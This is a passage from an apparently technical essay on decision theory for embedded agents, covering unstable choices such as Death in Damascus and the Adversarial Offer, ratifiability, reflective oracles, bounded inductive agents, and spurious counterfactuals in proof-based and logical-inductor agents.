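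The other argument is that an agent's decisions serve common purposes, much as the parts of an animal mostly do, so good advice should not set them against each other. A shark's skin, for example, helps it glide. Under a formal test Demski suggests, a procedure involves conflict if some other procedure would be better when evaluated from at least one of the decision-points it passes through and worse from none.

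This test does not show that two-boxing in Transparent Newcomb is a mistake. For an agent who sees a full box, is certain of it, and cares only about the money in front of it, one-boxing loses $1,000, so switching to it is not an improvement from every standpoint. Demski in effect concedes this, since he allows an agent to care only about the world it turns out to be in, and such an agent may update fully on what it sees. He also calls the picture incomplete. His argument does show that the answer depends on whether the agent's decision points share a purpose, which the description of a test problem ought to specify.

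The two theories do compete whenever somebody has to build an agent or choose a rule to live by, because the agent in front of the full box will either take the $1,000 or leave it. MacAskill judges the act and the character separately, and on his view a person with the right character will perform the wrong act here. This view is coherent, but it means that a critic can't refute a theory of right acts by showing that its followers are poor, and that a defender can't use the dominance argument to recommend the theory to a designer.

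### A checklist for admitting a test problem

1. Say whether the test judges an act, a policy or a kind of agent, and when the comparison starts. Discard any objection to a theory that relies on a different choice.
2. Write the problem as a function of the decision procedure, with every call and every decision-point in view. In Transparent Newcomb, state which observation the predictor considers.
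3. Check that two procedures which return the same acts get the same payoff. If the problem charges for computation, state the charge and compare the candidates over a class of questions.
4. Look for calls on decision-points that belong to some other problem, and reject payoffs that depend on them.
5. Look for a particular theory written into the environment, such as a copy of Fiona or a father who follows FDT. Run the problem both with that part fixed and with the candidate in its place, and report both results.
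6. Insert the candidate, work out what happens, and compare this with the beliefs the problem gives it. Name the definition of calibration in use. If the beliefs come out false, as in the Smoking Lesion, don't count a resulting loss against the theory.
7. Before ranking two theories, repeat the previous check for both, and give both agents the same preferences, including how much each cares about outcomes in situations it knows are not its own.

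## Testing for a consistent answer when the agent can foresee its own choice

In some problems, an agent struggles to form calibrated beliefs about its own choice, because any such belief gives it a reason to choose differently. A good decision theory should still recommend a choice in these cases, and should recommend the same choice after the agent learns of the recommendation. A theory fails if no possible agent could follow it. It can also fail less visibly, if its advice reverses as soon as the agent accepts it or if it leads a predictable agent to make purchases that lose money on average.

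### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the smallest example. An artificial agent has two options. Option a₀ always has value 1/2. Option a₁ has value 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, picks a₀, and value 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is deterministic and logically omniscient, and always picks the option with the higher value.

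1. The program returns either a₀ or a₁, and the agent knows which.
2. If it returns a₀, then a₁ is worth 1. That is more than 1/2, so the agent picks a₁.
3. If it returns a₁, then a₁ is worth 0. That is less than 1/2, so the agent picks a₀.
4. Both cases contradict themselves, so no such agent exists.

A tester can't dismiss the problem as unfair, since the payoff depends only on which option the program returns. Avoiding the contradiction requires dropping determinism, omniscience, or the way the agent values its options. In step 2 the agent values a₁ at 1, but no deterministic agent who takes a₁ ever receives 1. An agent that values a₁ by what it would get conditional on taking it assigns it 0 and takes a₀ without contradiction. This is EDT's calculation, and it requires the agent to give a₁ some positive probability. An omniscient agent that knows it will take a₀ gives a₁ zero probability,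 so EDT also fails here under omniscience, though because the value of a₁ is undefined.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper brought an older story into decision theory. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book based on a reliable forecast of where the man will be. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo, but choosing either city is evidence that he should have chosen the other.

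Suppose that the forecasts are right 90% of the time, and that survival is worth 1 and death 0. Let a be the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that Death will be waiting there is then

q = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

CDT values staying at q and going at 1 − q. If he is sure that he will go, staying is worth 0.9 and going 0.1. If this makes him sure that he will stay instead, the two values swap. CDT always gives him an answer, but the answer changes once he is sure he will act on it. EDT values both cities at 0.1 and is indifferent.

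Now suppose the ride to Aleppo reduces the value of going by 0.1. EDT recommends staying, which is worth 0.1, while going is worth 0. FDT also recommends staying, provided that the forecast comes from a model of the man's decision function. CDT values staying at q and going at 0.9 − q, which are equal when q is 0.45 and a, his probability of going, is 43.75%. CDT recommends going when a is below 43.75% and staying when a is above it, so it recommends the city he thinks he is less likely to choose, except when a is between 43.75% and 50%.

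### How a predictable buyer loses money

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which this instability causes a financial loss. The case, called the Adversarial Offer, resembles Death in Damascus and, even more closely, a case by Spencer and Wells. A seller offers a buyer two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right, and he has no random device whose outcome she can't foresee.

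A buyer who takes a box finds $3 in it a quarter of the time. He gets back $0.75 on average for his $1, a loss of $0.25, so an EDT agent buys nothing.

A CDT agent uses the probability that a box is full before taking his own choice into account. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of B1 and a purchase of B2. They add up to 1. Box B1 is full if she predicted anything other than B1, and likewise for B2, so

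- P(B1 is full) = p₀ + p₂
- P(B2 is full) = p₀ + p₁

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. Whatever he believes about the prediction, he therefore expects at least one box to be worth $1.50 or more, for a profit of at least $0.50. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and that its expected value is $0.75.

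The scheme still works if the seller is right only 51% of the time instead of 75%, as long as she puts in $2.02 instead of $3. The CDT buyer then values one of the boxes at $1.01 or more, but the box he buys holds about $0.99 on average.

The buyer can lose money without holding a false belief, whereas in the Smoking Lesion the agent's beliefs were to blame. A deterministic CDT agent can't have fully accurate beliefs here, because if he knows that he will take B1, he should think it only 25% likely to be full, and under CDT he should then take B2. But suppose that the buyer is evenly torn between the boxes, and that he breaks the tie by a quirk that varies from day to day and that the seller can read with 75% accuracy. If her mistakes always name the other box, each box is full half the time. He is then right to think each box 50% likely to be full, but he still buys every day and loses $0.25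 a day on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the scheme to a Dutch book, a set of deals that guarantees a loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He is then certain to lose $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Tuesday's choice causes the problem, since an EDT agent on Monday who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too.

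### Causalist replies

Lewis defended two-boxers in Newcomb's problem by arguing that they never had a choice about the million. That defence doesn't apply to the buyer of a box, because he could have kept his dollar.

The seller needs to predict a CDT agent only slightly better than chance, and most people are that predictable. This weakens the objection that no one could predict a CDT agent well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic program can't avoid prediction by a seller who has its source code. Denying that such a program follows CDT would mean that CDT offers no guidance to a large class of agents.

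Another reply is that CDT was never meant for such cases, so they are not a fair test of it. Anyone who uses Newcomb's problem to argue for CDT will find this reply hard to defend, since that problem also has a predictor.

The causalist might instead accept the loss in the Monday version as a harmless change of perspective. CDT's recommendations already change over time in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor examines the agent, CDT recommends paying to be committed to taking one box, and afterwards it recommends taking both. But that change occurs because the agent loses its influence over the contents of the box. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, CDT treats Tuesday's choice as one more thing to forecast, and on Tuesday it no longer does.

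Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It is at least a strong counterexample to the theory as it stands, so a causalist's remaining option is to amend the theory.

### Ratifiability and settled beliefs

Richard Jeffrey, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), advised agents to choose only what they would still prefer once they were sure of having chosen it. He proposed this as an amendment to EDT. In its causal form, an option is ratifiable if CDT ranks it highest under the beliefs the agent would have on learning that it will take that option. Only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem. Neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus, and nothing is in the Adversarial Offer:

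| What the buyer is sure he will do | Expected profit on B1 | Expected profit on B2 | What CDT then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy B1 | −$0.25 | at least $1.25 | B2 |
| buy B2 | at least $1.25 | −$0.25 | B1 |
| buy nothing | at least $1.25 | at least $1.25 | a box |

Ratifiability can also fail to rule out a worse option. Suppose a perfect predictor puts $2 in box A if she foresees that the agent will take A, puts $1 in box B if she foresees that it will take B, and leaves the other box empty. An agent that is sure of taking B believes that A is empty, so B is ratifiable. A is also ratifiable and pays twice as much, but ratifiability gives no reason to prefer it.

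Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), treats the wavering as part of a calculation that the agent should finish. The agent starts with some probabilities for its own acts, works out which acts look better than average, shifts probability towards them, revises its beliefs about the prediction, and repeats. Suppose the man in Damascus starts with a 20% chance of going to Aleppo. Staying is then worth 0.26 and going 0.64, so he raises the probability of going. At 60%, staying is worth 0.58 and going 0.32, so he lowers it. If his adjustments are small enough, he settles at 43.75%, where both options are worth 0.45. Frank Arntzenius, in *No Regrets* (2008), and James Joyce, in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), defend versions of the view that an agent should act only on settled beliefs. Roughly, Joyce lets the agent pick either option at that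 point, while Arntzenius holds that rationality requires the settled probabilities themselves.

This provides a stable recommendation, but not necessarily a profitable one. The man who has settled at 43.75% may ride to Aleppo, giving up 0.1 for a journey that leaves his chance of survival at 10%. In the Adversarial Offer, a deliberating buyer settles on an even split between the boxes, since each seems to offer an expected gain of at least $0.50. He gives no weight to refusing, and if the seller can still tell which box he will take, the buyer loses $0.25 on average. The agent's initial confidence can also affect the outcome. In the example with $2 and $1, an agent that starts out less than one-third confident of taking A drifts towards B and ends up with $1.

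### Randomising

An even split is much more useful if the agent can toss a coin that nobody can forecast. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Against an accurate predictor, tossing the coin is ratifiable but playing heads is not. In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who picks a box by tossing an unpredictable coin finds $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average.

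Orthodox CDT never gives the agent a positive reason to toss the coin, because a toss is worth only the average of the two options. An agent that breaks ties alphabetically follows CDT correctly but will lose money. If B1 always holds an extra cent, the options may not even be tied.

The seller can also adapt by filling neither box if she predicts a coin toss. A buyer who is sure that he will toss then expects two empty boxes and would rather keep his dollar, so tossing isn't ratifiable either. Or she might watch him and empty the boxes if she sees him toss. Tossing now causes a loss, so CDT tells him not to toss. He chooses a box without the coin and loses as before. The ratificationist could reply that the decision to randomise should itself be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that one might as well deny that Newcomb-like problems are possible.

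Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring randomisation at all. In much of the literature on learning from repeated choices, an agent is required to have low regret, meaning that it should earn nearly as much as the best rule available in hindsight. In a repeated Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent that always takes a₀ earns 1/2 a round, the most that any deterministic agent can earn. Yet its regret grows by 1/2 every round, because a₁ would have earned 1. Only an agent with independent randomness can keep regret low here, and they point out that minimising regret can require an agent to minimise the rewards it actually gets.

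### Do agents have probabilities for their own acts?

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn reject the assumption, behind both ratifiability and deliberation, that an agent has a probability for an act while deliberating about it. As Levi puts it, deliberation crowds out prediction. One argument is that a person's betting odds on her own act don't show how likely she thinks it is, as her odds on rain would, because she can win the bet by choosing accordingly. On this view, the man in Damascus has no value of a to revise, so he never begins to waver.

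The obvious objection is that people do predict choices they are still considering, as when someone sincerely says that she is thinking over an offer and will probably accept. Joyce and Alan Hájek have both defended such predictions. The betting argument seems to show that one way of measuring the probabilities people assign to their own choices fails, but it leaves open whether those probabilities exist.

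The man's other beliefs can also commit him to a probability for his own act. If he thinks Death is 58% likely to be in Aleppo, and he accepts that the forecasts are right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses, the formula for q implies a 60% chance that he will go there himself. He can avoid having a probability for his act only by giving up his opinion about Death's whereabouts or his belief in the forecasts' accuracy.

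The view doesn't block the money-extraction argument either. That argument uses only p₀, p₁ and p₂, the probabilities for the seller's prediction, and Levi and Spohn have no general objection to assigning probabilities to what other people have done. Spohn later developed a theory that recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and, as Oesterheld and Conitzer read it, declining both of the seller's boxes.

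### Keeping two-boxing without the loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe one amendment that avoids the loss and still recommends two-boxing. The buyer keeps several probability distributions instead of one and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. If one distribution gives B1 a 25% chance of being full and another gives B2 the same chance, both boxes have a worst-case value of −$0.25, and he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays $1,000 more under every distribution, so it also has the better worst case. Under the same rule, the man in Damascus stays home if his distributions range from q = 0.1 to q = 0.9, because staying is worth at least 0.1 and going might be worth 0.

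This approach gives up a principle that many people find attractive. B1 and B2 are roughly complementary bets (one pays when the other doesn't), and some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept one of such a pair. An agent with a single probability distribution does so, which lets the seller profit. It is debatable whether this example is reason enough to reject the principle.

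Making CDT rank policies is less effective. It prevents the payment on Monday, because refusing both offers is better than paying $0.20, but it makes no difference in the original offer, which involves only one decision.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues drop the assumption of logical omniscience and judge an agent by what it learns over an endless series of decisions. In round t, the agent sees a set of options, picks one, estimates its reward, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given.

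A hypothesis, in their sense, is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward. The agent is judged relative to a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. There are two conditions:

1. No overestimation. The average of the agent's estimates minus its rewards, over the first T rounds, must not stay above zero as T grows.
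2. Coverage. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in a round if it promises more than the agent's estimate. If this happens infinitely often, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some of the rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of reward minus promise over those tests, must fall towards minus infinity across the rounds in which it outpromises the agent.

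An agent that satisfies both conditions is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. The first condition is weak by itself, since an agent could meet it by always estimating 0. Coverage raises the estimates to what reliable hypotheses promise, and the first condition then requires the rewards to match those estimates.

When the agent faces a Simplified Adversarial Offer in every round, one hypothesis recommends a₀ and promises a reward of 1/2. The reward is exactly 1/2 whenever the agent tests this hypothesis, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0. The agent can therefore let it outpromise only finitely often, so the agent's own estimate must be at least 1/2 in all but finitely many rounds. By the first condition, the agent's average reward must then be at least 1/2 in the limit. Since a₁ gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take a₀ in a share of rounds that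 approaches 100%.

What about a hypothesis that recommends a₁ and promises 1? It outpromises any agent that estimates 1/2, so the agent has to keep testing it. Each test pays 0 and lowers its record by 1. If the agent runs these tests in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes ten of them in the first 1,000 rounds, which brings the record to −10 and the agent's average reward to 0.495. After a million rounds the average is 0.49999. Testing costs nothing in the limit. (How an agent should explore options it expects to be bad is a problem of its own.)

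The same reasoning applies to the offer with two boxes, once the dollar amounts are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Buying nothing always breaks even, so a BRIA must at least break even on average. If the seller remains 75% accurate, the share of rounds in which the agent buys must therefore approach zero. More generally, the paper proves that whenever the agent can efficiently identify an option with a guaranteed payoff, its long-run average reward is at least the average of those guarantees.

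Such agents can be built using the paper's method, which holds an auction among the hypotheses each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth, but a small allowance lets them bid again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Some extra time is unavoidable because, except in trivial cases, a BRIA that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time bound can't itself run within that bound.

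The criterion therefore meets the consistency requirement without assuming an impossible agent, but only in the long run. A BRIA could take a₁ for the first million rounds, and the theory gives no guidance for someone who meets the offer only once. A causal decision theorist will also notice that the criterion scores agents by the rewards they actually receive, as one-boxers do. BRIAs learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem. When they play against each other, a folk theorem allows a wide range of outcomes, including cooperation.

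### Agents that predict a world containing themselves

Another approach keeps the ideal of perfect prediction and gives up determinism. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts with Matching Pennies between two programs that have each other's source code. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. A device that could tell whether any ordinary program halts wouldn't help, because the players would then be using the device, and it can't answer questions about programs that use it.

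A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the same oracle. If M is sure to halt with output 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

- If the probability is above p, the answer is yes.
- If the probability is below p, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

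The last rule prevents a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the program returns 1 half the time, and both answers are allowed. The Simplified Adversarial Offer has the same structure if we read 1 as taking a₁. An optimising agent with such an oracle takes each option half the time, so a₁ yields 1/2 on average, the same as a₀, and there is no contradiction.

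Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build CDT agents. For an agent with two acts and utilities between 0 and 1, let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities that result from replacing its output with 0 or 1. A helper program returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, averaged over whatever is uncertain. This probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better, so the agent queries the oracle about whether it exceeds 1/2 and acts on the answer. When several such agents play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Every Nash equilibrium of the game also corresponds to some reflective oracle.

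A fixed-point theorem guarantees that reflective oracles exist, but the solution resembles the unpredictable coin. Each call to the oracle is independent of every other call, so a predictor with the same oracle can learn that an agent is evenly divided between two options but not which one it will choose. No seller in this setting could predict an evenly divided buyer's choice with 75% accuracy. Reflective oracles therefore give a consistent answer by ruling out the predictor who could exploit CDT.

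*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops an evidential alternative. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and treats itself as outside the environment. The paper's agent instead considers whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's perceptions and its actions. To evaluate an act, the agent conditions on the act as well as its history, so the act counts as evidence about which universe it is in. After acting, the agent updates on both the act and the result. The paper leaves FDT aside, partly because FDT is hard to formalise for sequences of decisions.

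The approach needs two assumptions about the agent's beliefs. The first, a grain of uncertainty, is that the agent gives every possible history and act a positive probability, so it never has to condition on an act of probability zero. Including one completely random universe among the hypotheses is enough to satisfy this assumption. The second, a grain of truth, is that the agent gives positive weight to the universe it is actually in. Its predictions of itself and of everything else then converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities.

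The grain of truth is much harder to obtain. Suppose two agents each consider a list of policies the other might follow. Each agent's best policy depends on its own list and may be missing from the other agent's list. Adding the missing policy changes the other agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. The lists therefore have to contain the policies that are optimal given those lists. Meulemans and colleagues show how to achieve this with reflective oracles and with a new oracle they call a reflective universal inductor.

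| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query asks | how likely a given program is to return 1 | how likely the agent's own predictive model makes the next bit |
| Programs that never halt | their missing probability goes to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | their missing probability is left out |
| Agents' prior beliefs | may differ | must be the same |
| Planning | can extend over an infinite future | a limited number of steps, which can grow over time |

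An agent of this sort that repeatedly faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer and has learned that a₁ yields nothing when taken will choose a₀ and need not randomise. But accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good choices. The paper proves that an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to reach the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even when it has a grain of truth.

No computer program can implement either oracle exactly. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), however, some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answers. The paper also identifies the assumption that all players use the same oracle as critical and hard to justify. Different oracles can correspond to different Nash equilibria, so two agents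 with different oracles could each have consistent beliefs about the game and still be wrong about each other.

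## Testing how the theory judges options the agent will not take

An agent can predict its own behaviour perfectly and still choose badly, because it may be wrong about the options it turns down. A good theory should give the agent a correct estimate of each option's payoff, including any option the agent can prove it will refuse. Checking these estimates is hard because the agent never takes the refused option and so never sees its actual payoff. A tester has to know the payoffs independently and look for spurious counterfactuals, which are false beliefs about an option that lead the agent to refuse it and therefore go untested.

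### Conditioning on an act that will not happen

The simplest test is the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses the problem to show how hard it is to write a rule that reliably picks the $10.

Suppose an EDT agent knows that it will take the $5. To value the $10, it has to add up, over every possible payoff v,

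v × P(payoff is v and the agent takes the $10) / P(the agent takes the $10)

Both probabilities are zero, so the $10 has no defined value.

If every act has a small probability, the agent can calculate an expected value for each one, but the result can still be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will take its best option only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. In *Embedded Agency*'s version, the agent almost always takes the left of two paths. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10, a ray sends the agent right once in a million trips, and the damage from the ray subtracts 100. The agent goes right only when a ray strikes it, so the expected value given that it goes right is 10 − 100 = −90, and it keeps going left.

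The agent correctly believes that trips to the right go badly. The problem is therefore calibrated for this agent, so the defense that worked for EDT in the Smoking Lesion does not apply. The agent's mistake is to infer what going right would cause from a true correlation between going right and being damaged.

CDT does better here. It sets the act to "right" and leaves the chance of a ray at one in a million, so it values the right path at almost exactly 10. But it needs a model of the world in which the act is a single item that the agent can set. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a real machine's act comes from many transistors, and that a model without them may miss side effects, such as a choice that might take so much computation that the machine overheats. A correct estimate has to leave out whatever would have caused the agent to choose the option but keep everything that choosing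 it would involve.

### Proof-based UDT

An agent can avoid conditional probabilities altogether by looking for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein give a version of UDT that does this. It receives a description of the environment E, which returns an outcome, and of the agent's program A, which returns a policy. It relies on Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that is strong enough to describe how programs run. The procedure is:

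1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and start with the best.
2. For each policy in turn, ask whether PA proves "if A returns this policy, then E returns this outcome".
3. If PA proves this for some policy, return that policy and stop.
4. Otherwise, move to the next outcome and go back to step 2.
5. If the outcomes run out, return the policy that comes first in the alphabet.

No real computer could carry out step 2, because no program can always determine whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein assume a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can, because they want to define the best choice rather than write a practical program.

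Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, run the procedure on a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The procedure first looks for a proof in PA that cooperating or defecting yields 3. It finds neither, because the other program always makes the same choice. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. A graph-based version would need someone to mark the copies first, but this procedure doesn't, because any proof about the payoff must establish that the other player is a copy.

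The procedure can fail if no suitable proof exists. This may happen when the environment involves chance or when other agents are searching for proofs about what the procedure will do.

### A program that always returns Low

The word "if" causes a more basic problem. In logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. Similarly, if PA refutes X, it proves "if X then Y" for every Y. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

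Soares and Fallenstein apply the procedure to a program that always returns Low. In its environment, High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. PA easily proves that the program returns neither High nor Med, so it also proves every claim about what returning either one would yield.

| Policy | Payoffs that PA proves for it | What it really pays |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3, 2 and 1 | 3 |
| Med | 3, 2 and 1 | 2 |
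| Low | 1 | 1 |

The procedure starts with the outcome 3. If it considers Med before High, it finds a proof that Med yields 3 and names Med the best policy. If it considers High first, it gives the right answer for an equally bad reason, so a tester who tries only one order could pass a faulty theory.

Soares and Fallenstein take seriously the objection that a program with a fixed output has no options, so there is nothing to get right. They ask whether a rock with the word "Low" on it is an agent. Every deterministic program has a fixed output for a given input, so the objection needs some way to separate agents from rocks.

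The procedure is safer when it evaluates itself. Suppose that A is the procedure, and that PA proves that A will not return Med. PA then proves that Med yields 3, the best outcome on the list. The procedure must therefore return either Med, which would contradict the proof, or another policy that provably yields 3. If PA proves only truths, that other policy really does yield 3. (Their longer paper concludes that PA can never prove that the procedure will refuse a policy. That is too strong. If the procedure checks High first and PA proves that High yields 3, PA can also prove that the procedure stops there and refuses Med.)

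### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

This protection depends on how the agent searches. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that knows its own program and looks for a proof that the $5 is the better choice. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. Given enough time, it always finds a proof and takes the $5, even though the $10 is worth more.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result about what a system such as PA can prove about its own proofs. If PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S is true", it also proves S.

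Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. The agent then finds a proof that the $5 is better, and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its condition is false.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. This reasoning uses only the agent's program and the rules of the game, so PA can carry it out.
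5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

PA has not proved anything false, because the agent does leave the $10, and that is enough to make the second half of S true. The theory goes wrong by treating "if I take the $10, I get $0" as information about what the $10 is worth. A longer search does not help, because it only makes the agent more certain to find the proof.

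This agent takes the $10 only by default, so the example may look rigged. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) derives the same result for an agent that treats the bills more evenly, based on a model by Vladimir Slepnev. This agent looks for a provable payoff for each bill and takes the bill with the higher one. The result now requires the agent to know something about the order of its search. Suppose it knows that it would find a proof of "the $10 yields 0" before a proof of any other payoff for the $10, if both existed. If PA proved that the agent takes the $5, PA would also prove that the $10 yields 0. The agent would find this proof first and take the $5. So if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent does take the $5, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that it does.

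Searching for short proofs first helps in the plain five-and-ten problem, because a very short proof shows that taking the $10 yields 10. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a more complicated environment lengthens the legitimate proofs while leaving the spurious ones about as short as before. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

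People sometimes hold odd beliefs about options they refuse. Someone who is sure she will take a $10 bill over a $5 bill might think she would take the $5 only if she were blind. Her belief does no harm, because the $5 is worse anyway. A tester who records only which bill an agent takes can therefore miss a fault in its reasoning. Checking the agent's estimates directly, or rerunning the problem with the payoffs swapped, is safer.

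### Search order and the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen works out when an agent of this kind avoids this problem. His agent has a list of possible payoffs for each act. It goes through each list in order and records the first payoff it can prove. He shows that it always records either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. PA can prove a false payoff for an act only if it also proves that the agent will not perform the act. In that case PA proves every payoff for the act, so the agent records the first one on the list.

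The order therefore affects the choice only through the first entry on each list. If the agent starts with 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill, it takes the $5, but if it starts with 10 for both, it takes the $10. Only starting every list with the highest possible payoff guarantees the best choice whatever the true payoffs are. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure is safe when it evaluates itself because it also looks for the best outcomes first.

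Starting with the highest payoff works much like the chicken rule, proposed by Vladimir Nesov. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not perform some act. If so, it performs that act at once. As long as everything PA proves is true, PA can't prove that the agent will not perform an act, because the agent would then perform it. So PA can no longer prove a claim about what the agent would get from an act merely by proving that the agent will not perform it.

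The rule has several drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and he leaves open whether it would delete the rule from its program if it could. If it would, the rule conflicts with reflective stability. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. In one framework he discusses, immediately taking any act with probability zero may raise that act's probability only to an infinitely small value. Finally, the rule is harmless only while the agent's logic is sound. If the logic is unsound, the rule can trigger, and the agent then performs an act without considering its consequences.

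### What a logical inductor learns about refused options

Unlike an agent that acts only on proofs, a logical inductor can use experience, because it assigns probabilities to claims it has not yet proved or refuted. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea as a market. Each day the reasoner sets prices for shares in claims, and a share is worth $1 if its claim is true. Meanwhile, a slower process keeps publishing statements it has proved. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss.

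The sixteenth requirement in *Logical Induction* concerns impossible suppositions, and nobody has shown that logical inductors meet it. Soares and Fallenstein's shorter paper gives an example that illustrates the requirement. Mathematicians suspect that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve but their solutions are easy to check. We can imagine how internet cryptography would fail if P = NP, and our reasoning would still seem right after a proof that P ≠ NP. By the principle of explosion, however, a false supposition formally implies every consequence equally.

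One theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues comes close to what is needed. If the axioms do not refute a claim, its probability stays above zero in the limit, which makes it easy to condition on. But a deterministic agent's output is provable, so the axioms refute any claim that it acts otherwise, and the theorem does not cover such claims.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example that exploits this gap. An agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the payoff from each bill and takes the bill with the higher estimate. A trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets every day that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and $0 if it takes the $10. The second bet is void unless the agent takes the $10. Because she is rich enough to set the prices, the agent expects nothing from the $10 and takes the $5. That voids her second bet, so she loses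 no money and can do the same the next day. Nobody can profit by correcting her, so the agent can meet the criterion forever and still take the $5.

One reply in the discussion below the essay points out that a modified logical inductor would solve this version, where the payoffs are easy to prove, provided that it respects basic logic and is certain of whatever has a proof. The problem remains when an agent has to learn the payoffs from experience. Another reader suggests adding wealthy traders who keep the probability of every act above some minimum. A reply explains that this isn't enough, because the bad bets lose money only if the agent sometimes performs the act.

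### Exploration and its dangers

The agent might therefore try every option now and then through epsilon-exploration, picking an act at random with some small probability ε. The wealthy trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the $10, and the agent learns to take the $10 except when it explores.

Exploration can also fix the problem in the cosmic-ray case. Suppose the agent goes right at random on one trip in a thousand, and because of a cosmic ray on one trip in a million. Rays then cause only about one in a thousand of its trips to the right, and the expected payoff from going right rises from −90 to about 9.9.

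The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. *Embedded Agency* suggests having the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. This extends the chicken rule from acts with probability zero to acts with very low probability.

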